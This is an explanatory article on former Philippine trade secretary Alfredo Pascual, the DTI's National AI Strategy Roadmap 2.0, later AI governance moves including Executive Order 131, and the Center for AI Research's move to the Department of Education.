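# Alfredo Pascual and the Philippines' National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0

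## Who is Alfredo Pascual, and what does the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 say?

Alfredo "Fred" Pascual (born 1948) is a Filipino development banker and former university president who served as the Philippines' Secretary of Trade and Industry from June 2022 to August 2024. On 3 July 2024 his Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0, a plan to build up artificial intelligence research in the country and get Filipino businesses to use the technology. It updated a roadmap that DTI had launched in May 2021 under Pascual's predecessor, Ramon Lopez. A new Center for AI Research (CAIR) opened at the same event. Four weeks later the president's communications office announced Pascual's resignation.

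DTI came to AI policy through industrial policy, although the country's science department or its department for information and communications technology might seem a more natural home for it. DTI (2024) presented the roadmap at launch as part of the country's industrial strategy and of its own work under the Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act, which is meant to make Philippine industry more sophisticated and diverse. Two days later, DTI (2024) made the link stronger by placing both the roadmap and CAIR under the act's mandate. *Philippines*, by the lawyers Tupaz and Escobiñas (2024), lists some of the act's incentives for domestic firms, including faster tax refunds, expedited processing and preference in government procurement. This focus on promoting industry gives a trade department good reason to push AI adoption, but nothing in the act, at least as the lawyers describe it, amounts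 to a power to regulate AI.

### Pascual's career

Pascual earned a chemistry degree (1969) and an MBA (1972) at the University of the Philippines. He worked in industry and investment banking in the 1970s, then taught finance at the Asian Institute of Management, a Manila business school, from 1980 to 1989. Two data scientists from the institute did the analysis for the 2021 roadmap.

From 1989 to 2008, Pascual worked at the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments and companies across the region. He started as an investment officer in its private-sector department, then directed divisions that financed private infrastructure and capital markets, and later advised on public-private partnerships. The bank later supported Roadmap 2.0.

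Pascual's presidency of the University of the Philippines (2011–2017) is the part of his record closest to the AI work. He set out to make the university research-intensive. He started an interdisciplinary research programme, funded new laboratories (among them a ₱350 million complex for the Philippine Genome Center), sent faculty abroad for advanced research and offered incentives for Filipino PhDs to come home. He also created an office to commercialise the university's inventions, to benefit both the researchers and the university. Roadmap 2.0 sets similar goals for the country: more research money, more researchers and research that ends up in companies. The 2021 roadmap already included all of these goals before he arrived at DTI, so the similarity doesn't show his influence.

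Pascual took office on 30 June 2022. Congress's Commission on Appointments passed over his nomination twice before confirming him in February 2023. On 31 August 2024, a month after the news of his resignation, Banco de Oro named him an independent director.

### The roadmap he inherited

Most of Roadmap 2.0's design comes from the 2021 document. In the 2021 launch speech, which DTI published, Lopez credited Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara of the Asian Institute of Management with the research and the overall plan. Legara later became CAIR's first head.

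DTI's *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021) takes its two pillars, Innovation and Implementation, from the Global AI Index, an international ranking of countries' AI capacity. Innovation covers research and commercial development, while Implementation covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment. Four "dimensions" cut across the pillars: Digitization and Infrastructure, Research and Development, Workforce Development, and Regulation. The dimensions are divided into seven "strategic imperatives", and these into 42 numbered tasks, each listed with the agencies responsible.

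Some tasks are much easier to check than others. One is to raise internet speeds in economic zones to at least the global averages, which were then about 40 megabits per second on mobile and 90 on fixed lines. The Philippines averaged roughly 18 on mobile and 27 on fixed lines. Another task is simply for agencies to promote lifelong learning. The document also includes some outside measures of success, such as climbing from 50th to the top 30 of the Global Innovation Index within five years and attracting at least five internationally recognised companies by 2023.

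Task 27 was to set up a National Center for AI Research, which would house a national data centre and a shared computing cloud for academics and small firms. Monterola said private companies would run it, as Jenina Ibañez (2021) reported for the newspaper BusinessWorld. CAIR is the later version of this idea.

### What Roadmap 2.0 contains

DTI posted all 57 pages of the 2021 roadmap, but no full text of Roadmap 2.0 has surfaced. Any account of its contents therefore relies on DTI's launch releases, a summary in the policy database of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and slides by CAIR's deputy head. It is a little unclear whether the text was final at launch, because Tupaz and Escobiñas, working from official talks and slide decks, wrote that DTI was aiming to finalise it by the end of 2024. The Philippines' national contact point supplied the database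 entry, the OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), and an OECD analyst updated it, so it is largely the government's description of its own plan.

By that description, Roadmap 2.0 keeps the two pillars and the seven imperatives. It has four dimensions, thirty tasks and six objectives. The objectives are to

- make local industries more competitive in the region and the world,
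- identify the areas where research money should go,
- promote research collaboration between government, industry and universities,
- prepare the workforce for future jobs,
- attract major industries to the country, and
- ensure responsible AI governance.

The roadmap's imperatives describe the work to be done. DTI's release gives little more than their titles, but the tasks listed under the same titles in the 2021 roadmap are the best guide to what several of them mean in practice.

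**Build a connected and networked environment.** This means faster, cheaper and more reliable internet access. In his *Message of Support* at the launch, planning secretary Balisacan (2024) said that AI also needs vast data storage. He urged the passage of the Konektadong Pinoy ("Connected Filipino") bill, which aimed to make internet services better and more affordable.

**Improve data access and value extraction.** In 2021 this meant publishing government data in machine-readable form, linking public and private datasets through a national data centre, and training analysts to find useful information in them. The reasoning was that small companies lack the data that large companies already have about their markets, and the staff to study it.

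**Transform education and nurture future AI talent.** The OECD summary mentions data literacy at all levels of education. On the university side, Gervacio (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules*, describes a call for more specialised AI degrees, support for PhD programmes, and curricula that include data science, machine learning and AI ethics. (Gervacio sorts the roadmap under five "pillars", which are an analytical grouping and shouldn't be confused with the official two.)

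**Upskill and reskill the workforce.** The roadmap calls for incentives to retrain people already in work. The 2021 tasks included company training programmes, short courses tailored to particular industries and an inventory of the jobs most exposed to automation.

The ethics and governance imperative, **Build an AI ecosystem "conscience"**, includes a proposed committee of experts in AI and data ethics.

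In 2021, "Master and push the boundaries of AI" was the heading for basic research, which DTI proposed to measure by publications, patents and technology disclosures. The tasks were to fund work on algorithms, recruit foreign experts and host international conferences.

**Accelerate innovation with AI** covers applied work, with money for AI startups and research on problems that companies have. The 2021 roadmap included dozens of suggested projects, from predicting machine failures in factories to detecting disease in crops and livestock. CAIR also belongs here because the 2021 plan for a research centre came under this imperative.

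The main source for how agencies divide the work is a slide by Sebastian Ibañez in *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (2025). Its seven lists of agencies appear to follow the order of the imperatives in DTI's release. The match seems reliable for infrastructure, education and ethics, but less certain for the two research imperatives, whose lists could be swapped. Where several agencies share an imperative, the first one named is presumably the lead.

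| Imperative | Agencies on Ibañez's slide |
|---|---|
| Connected and networked environment | Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) |
| Data access and value extraction | DICT, statistics authority, science department, Commission on Higher Education (CHED), DTI |
| Education and future talent | Department of Education, CHED, technical skills authority (TESDA) |
| Upskilling and reskilling | CHED, TESDA, science department, labour department, DTI, DICT |
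| AI ecosystem "conscience" | DTI, competition commission, intellectual property office, DICT, Anti-Red Tape Authority, science department |
| Pushing the boundaries of AI | DTI, science department, DICT, CHED |
| Accelerating innovation | Science department, DTI, CHED, DICT, planning agency (NEDA), finance, budget and labour departments |

DTI wrote the plan but appears in only five of the seven rows, while DICT appears in six. DTI isn't listed for internet access and schooling, on which nearly everything else depends. Pascual had no authority over the other departments, so he had a practical reason to say at the launch that the roadmap's success was "anchored on the implementation of a whole-of-nation approach", which meant breaking down silos between sectors. Balisacan committed NEDA to the work, offering to assess the economic effects of new technologies and to help draft policy and legal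 frameworks. He also warned that public institutions had limited internal capacity to oversee AI.

### What changed from 2021

The National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 differs less from the first edition than its number suggests. In *Philippine AI Governance* (2025), published by the Singapore-based commentary site Fulcrum, Enriquez treats the second edition as building on the same four areas as the first while taking stock of generative AI, and the roadmap's structure supports that reading.

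Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, is the clearest addition. DTI launched the first roadmap a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and its list of research topics includes machine learning, computer vision, robotics and "Quantum AI" but not generative models. Tupaz and Escobiñas say Roadmap 2.0 includes strategies for using generative AI in healthcare, agriculture, software and the creative industries. The OECD summary also lists deepfakes among the legal uncertainties.

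Roadmap 2.0 renames the 2021 roadmap's "Regulation" dimension "AI Governance and Ethics" and adds responsible governance as a sixth objective. These changes probably mark a shift of emphasis more than a new subject, though it is hard to judge how much is relabelling. The 2021 roadmap already had the "conscience" imperative. It discussed bias, privacy and the need to interpret what an algorithm does, and its last task was to form a committee of ethicists, human rights lawyers, academics and industry experts.

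The number of tasks fell from 42 to 30. Neither DTI's releases nor the OECD summary lists the 30, so it is unclear which tasks DTI dropped, merged or finished. The agency lists now include the finance and budget departments under a research imperative, whereas none of the 42 tasks in 2021 mentioned them by name. This is a sensible addition because the plan depends on new public money.

### Barriers to adoption and the research-spending target

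DTI's launch release lists four barriers to AI adoption in the Philippines: few local use cases, a shortage of people and equipment in industry, companies' difficulty forming a data strategy, and uncertainty about regulation. The OECD summary adds that the lack of use cases is worst for smaller firms and that the legal uncertainty concerns both intellectual property and deepfakes.

According to the 2021 roadmap, local firms could read about AI projects abroad but could not relate to them, and they would not risk the cost of computing without a clear return. Small enterprises, which make up 99% of Philippine businesses, often could not afford it anyway. Large firms could, but they lacked people who understood both the technology and the business, and risked spending heavily on systems that served no particular goal.

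All four barriers were on the 2021 list. A fifth barrier on that list, that many organisations did not understand what AI was, is missing from DTI's 2024 list, though lack of awareness appears again in Ibañez's slides of June 2025. The repetition suggests that DTI saw no reason to change the diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that nothing improved in three years, because none of these lists includes measurements.

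The most concrete number in Roadmap 2.0 is its priority target of spending 1% of GDP on research and development, a level DTI attributes to UNESCO. DTI put national spending at 0.30%. The target covers all research, and AI would be a small part of it. DTI also calls the target a "budget", although the 0.30% is gross expenditure, which normally includes spending by companies and universities as well as the government.

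Raising research spending from 0.30% to 1% of GDP would take nearly ₱180 billion more a year. Gervacio cites a World Bank figure of about US$440 billion for Philippine GDP in 2023. That is about ₱25.5 trillion at roughly ₱58 to the dollar, the rate implied by Tupaz and Escobiñas's conversions. Research spending would be about ₱77 billion a year at 0.30% of GDP and ₱255 billion at 1%. The estimate is rough because it mixes 2023 output with a 2024 exchange rate, and the gap grows as the economy does.

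The first roadmap also cited 1% of GDP as a benchmark and 2% as the level experts recommended, but it costed a more modest increase in spending, from just under 0.2% of GDP to 0.4%, which would take about ₱38.5 billion more a year. Closing the gap in Roadmap 2.0 would take between four and five times as much. DTI's release gives no target year or funding source.

### Roadmap 2.0 and NAIS-PH

Roadmap 2.0, officially abbreviated NAISR 2.0, is easy to confuse with the National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH), a separate plan from the science department (DOST) with its own strategies running to 2028. DOST's secretary, Renato Solidum, announced the NAIS-PH proposal on 30 April 2025 (DOST, 2025), nine months after Pascual left government. Ibañez's June 2025 slides show the two plans one after the other and label NAIS-PH as DOST's.

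DTI had already used almost the same name. Undersecretary Rafaelita Aldaba, who oversaw the department's innovation work, presented the 2021 roadmap in slides titled *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*. If a Philippine document refers only to "the national AI strategy", it may therefore mean any of three plans, and the issuing department and date are the surest way to tell which.

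## How did Pascual want AI governed, and what became of the roadmap?

Pascual wanted government, business and universities to work together on AI and use it responsibly, but he said very little in public about what rules companies should follow. Roadmap 2.0 is more specific, proposing a governance framework and a committee of ethics experts, but neither could bind a company without further legal action. After Pascual left, the science department (DOST) took over the lead on national AI policy, and in November 2026 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. put a new council in charge of coordinating it.

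### What Pascual said about regulation and ethics

Four public statements between November 2023 and July 2024 bear on the question, some of them only loosely.

The earliest statement comes from the AI Asia Expo, held from 7 to 9 November 2023 in Pasay, next to Manila. In the department's release, DTI (2023), Pascual said AI could drive the country's progress "through responsible integration, collaboration, and ethical considerations". He didn't say what irresponsible integration would look like or who should prevent it. The clearest warning in the release comes from the British ambassador, Laure Beaufils, who spoke of bad outcomes if AI lacked transparency and ethics. DTI also signed a memorandum with the Analytics Association of the Philippines at the event and presented it as part of a commitment to "promote and regulate" responsible AI use. But the release mentions only continued collaboration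 under the memorandum, and a memorandum with a private association gives DTI no new power over companies.

Pascual also met technology companies and investors in California that month. GMA Network's *Congress urged to pass national AI policy* reports that he told them DTI's AI strategy had four dimensions, one of which was regulation. (The article says only "last November", but the year must be 2023 because the article discusses a bill from May 2023 and Pascual left office in August 2024.) His remark is weak evidence of a personal view, because he was listing the parts of the 2021 roadmap, which had a regulation dimension before he joined DTI.

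On 7 June 2024 Pascual visited Singapore's Smart Nation Group, which guides that country's digital transformation, and met Andrea Phua of its National AI Group. Manila Bulletin's *Pascual eyes AI collaboration with Singapore's Smart Nation Group* (2024) quotes his aims for working with the group as economic growth, better public services and a competitive position for the Philippines. He didn't mention rules, although Singapore would be an obvious place to study light regulation because it governs AI mostly through strategies and model frameworks instead of a single AI law.

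The last statement is Pascual's call for a "whole-of-nation approach" at the launch of Roadmap 2.0 on 3 July 2024. The call was about coordination between sectors, and it is the closest he came to saying how the government should organise its AI work.

Pascual didn't say in any of the four whether the Philippines should have binding AI rules or penalties. He also didn't discuss severe risks, such as AI-assisted attacks or loss of human control over AI systems. That doesn't mean he opposed regulation or dismissed those risks. These were mostly trade events, where a trade secretary's job is to attract partners and investment, and the published accounts quote only a few sentences from each.

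### What the roadmap proposed

Roadmap 2.0 calls for a "robust and adaptive" governance framework, according to the OECD summary. "Adaptive" means that the government would keep reviewing the framework as the technology changed. DTI would develop the framework with other agencies, including the country's privacy commission, intellectual property office and competition commission. The summary doesn't specify each agency's role. Going by the agencies' existing jobs, the privacy commission might deal with personal data in AI systems, the intellectual property office with questions such as who owns AI-generated work, and the competition commission with firms that use AI or data to shut out rivals.

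The proposed committee of AI and data ethics experts would oversee how people use AI, ensure compliance and give regulatory guidance. It could give guidance without legal powers, but ensuring compliance is much harder because it requires rules and some way to investigate or punish those who break them. The OECD summary mentions neither. It is also unclear why the privacy commission, which already enforces a law that applies to many AI systems, is missing from the list of agencies for the ethics imperative on Ibañez's 2025 slide.

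DTI also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules, because legal uncertainty was one of the barriers to AI adoption that the roadmap was meant to address. A design firm, for instance, might hold off on using an image generator if it can't tell who would own the pictures. But a framework under continuous review could also create uncertainty unless the government fixed at least the basic duties.

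### Why the roadmap bound no company

A roadmap of this kind assigns tasks to government agencies, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The government can still encourage companies to follow it, and already had some means of doing so. Law.asia's *Artificial intelligence and the law in the Philippines* notes that AI research and the adoption of technologies such as AI and robotics may qualify for tax incentives under a 2022 investment plan.

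Binding duties come from laws passed by Congress and the regulations agencies issue under them. The best example for AI is the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which covers personal data whether or not the company processing it uses AI. The privacy commission has issued an advisory on how the act applies to AI systems, including during training and testing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the advisory covers subjects including transparency, fairness, data minimisation and people's rights over their data. But the central bank's AI principles for the institutions it supervises are nonbinding.

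House Bill 7913 shows what a stronger approach might have looked like. Representative Keith Micah Tan introduced it in May 2023, more than a year before the launch of Roadmap 2.0. According to GMA Network, it would have created two bodies:

- a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence under DOST, to advise on policy, evaluate the effects of AI and review existing policies, and
- an Artificial Intelligence Board, to regulate and supervise the development and use of AI systems.

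The bill also included an "AI Bill of Rights", which Enriquez describes in Fulcrum. It would have given people rights to privacy, protection from algorithmic discrimination, and a remedy or a way to opt out of AI systems.

The roadmap's ethics committee looks more like the bill's council than its board, which would have been a regulator backed by law. The bill would also have penalized anyone using an AI system that caused "unnecessary, unjustifiable, and indiscriminate" financial or moral damage to individuals. That wording might have been hard to enforce. If a prosecutor had to prove all three conditions, someone who used AI to defraud one carefully chosen victim could argue that the damage wasn't indiscriminate.

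The bill was still in committee in April 2025, along with at least five other AI bills in the House, and elections the following month meant their sponsors would have to refile them. Similar proposals soon followed. House Bill 13, as summarised in Policy Observatory's *HB 00013* (2025), would also create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence and penalise certain acts, and it adds measures on job displacement. House Bill 57, described in Policy Observatory's *HB 00057* (2025), would instead create a national AI code and set up a Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems under the information and communications department (DICT). The two bills differ on what kind of body should govern AI and where in the government it should sit.

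### How people received it

The planning agency NEDA gave the roadmap its "strong support" at the launch, but its secretary, Balisacan, doubted that the government was ready to regulate AI. Besides his warning about weak capacity for oversight, he said that the Philippines lagged in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights compiles.

Some researchers wanted Congress to back DTI's work on AI. At a forum before the launch of Roadmap 2.0, Eugene Rex Jalao, an industrial engineering professor at the University of the Philippines, said he hoped Congress would adopt the department's existing AI strategy.

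The lawyers Tupaz and Escobiñas welcomed Roadmap 2.0 and told businesses to treat it as a sign of legislation to come. They thought it plausible that the Philippines would follow the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for high-risk ones, because the country's privacy law had drawn on the same European developments that led to the EU's data protection regulation. They advised companies to start by complying with existing data governance policies. They also mentioned reports of resistance in the legislature to AI-friendly regulation, and connected that resistance with the country's protective attitude towards labour.

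Tupaz returned to the subject in June 2026 with Regina Carla Bayongan and Josh Huesca. All three were fellows or scholars of AI Safety Diliman, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Their Inquirer article, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, warns against copying foreign rules into "a comprehensive monolithic law". It argues that the country more urgently needs coordination, studies of the risks, and enough skilled staff to enforce whatever rules it chooses. Tupaz's earlier article predicted what Congress would do without recommending it, so the two don't contradict each other. But the emphasis had changed a lot in two years, during which Congress had passed no general AI law.

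Enriquez was more critical of the government's record. Writing in April 2025, he argued that it had paid plenty of attention to developing AI and had left a "significant regulatory gap" on its responsible use. He gave several reasons why the existing roadmaps weren't enough:

- Agencies were making rules piecemeal. The elections commission had banned deepfakes made for campaign disinformation, and DICT was working on a similar directive. Without a law or presidential order behind them, such efforts could overlap and confuse everyone.
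- Unclear rules could send foreign investors to countries with clearer ones.
- Agencies lacked technical staff, so harmful practices might go unpunished even if new laws passed.
- Foreign AI models could carry national security risks. He pointed to allegations that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek routinely asserted China's sovereignty over disputed waters in the West Philippine Sea.

The argument about investors is close to DTI's own point about legal uncertainty, so there Enriquez was mainly asking the government to act on a problem it had already identified. He also accepted that regulation alone wouldn't fix the country's AI lag, and called research spending and a pool of local experts equally important. Both were priorities of Roadmap 2.0.

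The House of Representatives' own policy research department proposed a way around the delays in Congress. In a 28-page report, Ephraim Valenzuela recommended an executive order that would serve as an interim framework until Congress passed a law and would create a government-wide AI council, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov't to issue EO on AI regulation*. The government eventually did something very similar, which is the closest it has come to officially answering these criticisms.

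### The lead moves to other departments

The first big change came on 26 March 2025, seven months after Pascual left, when the National Innovation Council approved an AI think tank with members from industry, universities and government. NEDA (2025) said the think tank would study the country's AI capabilities and likely future developments, and that its findings would inform policy. Marcos put DOST in charge of the think tank.

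DOST then moved quickly. It announced its NAIS-PH proposal on 30 April, five weeks after the council's decision. Marcos approved the strategy on 20 May, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*. The consultations behind Roadmap 2.0 had run from 2019 to 2024. DOST also consulted experts, agencies, companies and universities, according to *PBBM*, a release from the presidential communications office, but five weeks is little time for that, so it probably had much of the material already.

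The stated goal of NAIS-PH is to bring the benefits of AI to all sectors of society while taking a careful and responsible approach. When Marcos approved it, he told officials to work out which uses of AI best suited the country's needs and to avoid or mitigate the risks. Little of this conflicts with Roadmap 2.0. The larger change was that DOST now led a strategy that had the president's approval.

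NAIS-PH did not clearly cancel the older plan either. The Philippines' contact point added Roadmap 2.0 to the OECD's policy database on 24 April 2026, eleven months after Marcos approved NAIS-PH. The entry lists DTI as the responsible organisation and does not mention a successor. The government was apparently still presenting Pascual's roadmap abroad as a national strategy while DOST led AI policy at home.

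Meanwhile, DICT and the Civil Service Commission drafted a circular on the ethical and trustworthy use of AI in government, which drew on international principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). DICT was also developing an AI governance framework with other agencies, according to 2025 slides on the website of the state think tank PIDS.

By 2026, however, the framework on its way to the president came from the Department of Economy, Planning, and Development (DEPDev), formerly NEDA and still led by Balisacan. In late April, Undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon described the framework as human-centred and rights-based, and said it should create a "supportive and adaptive environment" for AI, according to the Inquirer's *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026). Balisacan later said it was more or less done. He told reporters that Marcos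 had recommended changes to make it "more workable and flexible", according to the Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*. It is unclear whether "flexible" meant lighter duties for companies or just a plan that agencies could carry out more easily. Balisacan's examples were about the government's own use of AI, including faster procedures, better monitoring of projects and help in fighting corruption.

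The result was a rather crowded field. Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz described the division of work in June 2026 roughly as follows:

| Body | AI policy work |
|---|---|
| DTI | Developed Roadmap 2.0 and started the Center for AI Research |
| DOST | Led the national AI strategy and promoted a new national research centre |
| Department of Education | Issued guidelines on AI in basic education and took over an AI research centre from DTI |
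| DEPDev | Was finalising the AI governance framework |
| DICT and Civil Service Commission | Worked on rules for government use of AI |
| Congress | Had at least 50 AI bills and resolutions before it |

No law or executive order had made any of these bodies the lead institution for developing and regulating AI. The Private Sector Advisory Council, a group of business leaders that advises the president, proposed a National AI Implementation Task Force at a meeting with Marcos on 5 August 2026 (Esguerra, 2026, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*). According to a summary on the website of the conglomerate Aboitiz, the council complained that the country already had several AI strategies but no single body to coordinate them.

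### Executive Order 131

Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026. It adopts a national AI governance framework and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to the president. The executive secretary, who heads the president's office, chairs the council, and the secretary of DEPDev is vice chair. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) lists four areas that the framework covers: ethical principles, standards for AI systems and assurance that they meet them, a set of risk-based policy tools, and the resources to support the other three. "Risk-based" normally means stricter requirements for uses of AI that could do more harm.

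The council's job is to coordinate, facilitate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026). Claire Castro, the palace press officer, said Marcos wanted a single direction for AI and clear governance. She also said the order was meant to ensure safe and ethical use, with enough safeguards to keep the public's trust (Docot, *Castro*, 2026).

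As the head of one department, Pascual could raise the problem of disputes between departments but had no power to resolve it. A council that answers to the president and is chaired by the executive secretary is in a much better position to do so.

DTI holds neither of the council's top two posts. Docot and Europa Press don't mention the department or Roadmap 2.0 in their accounts of the order, so it would be premature to say that the order repeals the roadmap. Readers would have to check the order's full text to find out whether it does, and whether DTI has an ordinary seat on the council. If the roadmap remains in force, it is presumably one of the other AI initiatives that the council supervises.

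The order's direct effect on companies is probably limited. An executive order can tell government departments what to do, but new criminal penalties need a law from Congress, where the AI bills were still pending in mid-2026. Before Congress passes a law, the council could still affect businesses by getting regulators to use their existing powers. The privacy commission, for example, can already act against a company whose AI system misuses personal data.

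## Did the Center for AI Research do what Pascual promised?

Most of what Pascual promised for the Center for AI Research (CAIR) either didn't happen or has no public record. CAIR was the one large part of Roadmap 2.0 that he could build inside his own department. It opened with a small team of data scientists and did some work for schools and small businesses, but there is no sign that any company paid it for research. The Department of Education (DepEd) took it over less than eight months after the launch, so Pascual's plan for a self-funding centre was never properly tested.

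### Three years from plan to opening

Under the 2021 roadmap, the privately run centre was to employ full-time scientists and engineers and work first on farming, transport, manufacturing, healthcare and disaster management, as Jenina Ibañez reported at the time.

Pascual first gave an opening date for CAIR on 22 August 2022, less than two months after taking office. He told a briefing for foreign chambers of commerce that it would open on 9 September, according to *PH AI research center to open in September* (2022), a news story that the European chamber (ECCP) reposted. At that point CAIR was still a partnership between government and private companies.

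The center didn't open that September, and a year later it still had no money. GMA News' *PH as AI 'center of excellence' among DTI's goals* reports that Undersecretary Aldaba told a Senate budget hearing on 3 October 2023 that DTI had asked for ₱200 million for CAIR two years in a row without success. The money would have paid for a building, salaries and supercomputers.

Partner companies had already provided a free building in San Pedro, Laguna, south of Manila, but Aldaba said DTI couldn't make full use of it without staff and computers, according to Inquirer's *DTI's AI research hub still unfunded in 2024 nat'l budget, says exec* (2023). Senator Loren Legarda worried that waiting for a new building would delay all the research until 2025 or later, and asked why DTI wasn't doing research and training in the meantime.

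At the same hearing, Pascual said he wanted the centre to follow the model of A*STAR, a public research agency under Singapore's trade ministry. Malaya's *DTI seeks add'l budget for AI center* quotes him as saying that CAIR would support "industry, not academic research". Large companies could hire consultants from abroad, so the centre would mainly help small firms adopt AI. It would also study AI ethics and AI's effect on jobs.

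The Tatak Pinoy Act, signed on 26 February 2024, finally led to progress on the centre. DTI said that day that the law would pave the way for CAIR, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Newly signed 'Tatak Pinoy' law to establish AI research center*. In May, Aldaba predicted that the centre would open in June or early July, with six or seven data scientists on a Makati office floor shared with other DTI projects, the Manila Bulletin reported.

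This time CAIR opened on schedule, on 3 July 2024. DTI named six people on the team: Erika Legara as chief AI and data officer, Sebastian Ibañez as deputy, and Jose Marie Antonio Minoza, Alvin Alon, Sebastian Felipe Bundoc and Christian Villarin. Legara had been founding academic director of the country's first master's programme in data science, according to Money20/20's *Dr Erika Fille Legara*.

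### How Pascual expected the centre to pay for itself

Pascual told reporters at the launch that the government would pay for CAIR at first. The centre would then sign research contracts with companies and other clients, and would need less public money as that income grew. He expected it to become "self-sustaining" eventually, though he said only that revenue would "hopefully" cover future expenses. Aldaba expected the centre to sustain itself within three years, according to the technology site NoypiGeeks.

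The Philippine News Agency (2024) recorded three promises specific enough to check:

- CAIR would do two projects for the government and two for companies in the rest of 2024.
- It would start earning revenue within the year.
- It would eventually move from DTI's office in Makati to a proposed National Innovation Gateway on the Diliman campus of the University of the Philippines, which Pascual used to run.

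There was some tension in the plan from the start because the small firms Pascual most wanted to help were the clients least able to pay for research. CAIR could have charged large companies and used the income to help small ones, but Pascual had told the Senate that large companies already got their advice elsewhere.

The Diliman move also depended on outside money, and reports differ on how much. At the 2023 hearing, Pascual said the Asian Development Bank had offered a loan of around US$300–400 million, which had led DTI to consider putting CAIR inside an "innovation hub". NoypiGeeks later reported a loan of ₱400 million (about US$7 million) for the Gateway. If these are the same loan, one report probably has the wrong currency.

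### The two budget figures

News reports of the launch gave two different budgets. The Philippine News Agency reported ₱70 million over two years (about US$1.2 million). ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research* reported that DTI had received an additional ₱350.5 million in its 2024 budget to fund CAIR.

The larger figure almost certainly covers the whole Tatak Pinoy programme. Tabile reported for BusinessWorld that Pascual said in May 2024 that DTI's 2024 budget for implementing the act was around ₱350 million. The Manila Bulletin, citing Aldaba, put CAIR's share of that at about ₱75 million. Even in ABS-CBN's story, Pascual says the centre's initial funds would come from "part of the allocation".

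Aldaba's ₱75 million, which came out of the 2024 allocation, differs slightly from Pascual's ₱70 million for two years. They may well be the same money, rounded or trimmed between May and July. The 2024 appropriations act doesn't show whether they are, because its lines for the trade secretary's office mention neither Tatak Pinoy nor CAIR. DBM, the budget department, published the act in December 2023, two months before the Tatak Pinoy Act existed.

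Either way, CAIR started with little more than a third of the ₱200 million that DTI had asked for. That might pay for a few data scientists in a shared office, but it was far too little for the building and supercomputers in the original request.

### What CAIR did at DTI

CAIR's best-documented activity is a roadshow on AI for small businesses, held at a Manila hotel on 21 October 2024. Companies including a waxing salon chain described how they used AI, according to DTI (2024). Ibañez said more events would follow in the Visayas and Mindanao, the country's central and southern island groups.

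Legara also pitched the centre to exporters. Companies would define a problem and hand over their data, and CAIR's staff would build a solution. She said many small firms still kept their records in notebooks, so there was no digital data to build a model from. She encouraged the firms to use the centre's free services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Newly created tech center cites benefits of AI to local SMEs*. Free help is a sensible way to attract first clients, but it brings in no revenue.

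The partnerships with technology organisations were at an early stage. At the launch, DTI said CAIR was exploring AI products from Amazon Web Services for government services, starting with healthcare and moving into agriculture in 2024. DTI was talking to AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, about research for Southeast Asian industries. DTI didn't announce a contract or a finished project with either organisation at the launch, and didn't mention either in its account of the October roadshow.

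CAIR's most substantial projects seem to have been for schools. In *'This is the future'*, Chi (2025) reported for Philstar that CAIR had begun designing tools for student well-being before DepEd took over. One used computer vision, software that interprets images, to detect stunting, wasting and disabilities in children.

DTI's releases list no research papers by CAIR. That is weak evidence that there were none, since researchers often publish without a press release.

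### Why the centre moved to the Department of Education

DepEd launched the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR) on 20 February 2025. DepEd (2025) said E-CAIR would "sustain, deepen, and expand" CAIR's mission, which DepEd described as advancing AI in education. But Pascual's centre was for industry, especially manufacturing, so the new mission was narrower and left out what mattered most to him.

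The two departments gave different reasons for the move. Education Secretary Sonny Angara said the centre seemed to be "no longer a priority under the current administration", so he had offered to use it for education. He presumably meant DTI's new leadership, since Marcos had been president throughout. Angara was also connected to the centre's funding, because he had co-authored the Tatak Pinoy Act as a senator.

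Pascual's successor, Cristina Roque, said that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025). This reversed the position of Pascual, who had chosen A*STAR as a model because he thought a trade department should have a research arm for industry. Neither Roque nor Angara said that CAIR had failed to find paying clients.

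On 15 April 2025 Roque gave DepEd ten laptops, bought with Tatak Pinoy money, to help with the "full transfer" of the centre, according to Daily Tribune's *DTI donates high-powered laptops to DepEd* (2025). Daily Guardian's *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education* (2025) reported that the transfer was due to finish by June. DTI said it would keep exploring AI for small firms, but there is no sign that it kept a separate research centre. Malaya's report treats E-CAIR as the same centre under a new name, so CAIR has almost certainly stopped operating at DTI.

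The centre's two leaders moved with it. Legara became E-CAIR's managing director and thanked Angara for "adopting" the centre. In June 2025, Ibañez had the same deputy title at E-CAIR that he had held at CAIR. It is unclear what happened to the other four people named at the launch.

E-CAIR had a much clearer list of projects than CAIR ever published. Ibañez presented seven in June 2025:

- **SIGLA** screens for stunted and underweight pupils.
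- **SABAY** screens for learners with disabilities.
- **PAARAL** analyses government subsidies for basic education.
- **LIGTAS** maps natural hazards around schools.
- **TALINO** matches schools' needs with donors.
- **DUNONG** analyses the results of the qualifying exam for school heads.
- **SALIKSEEK** answers common questions using generative AI.

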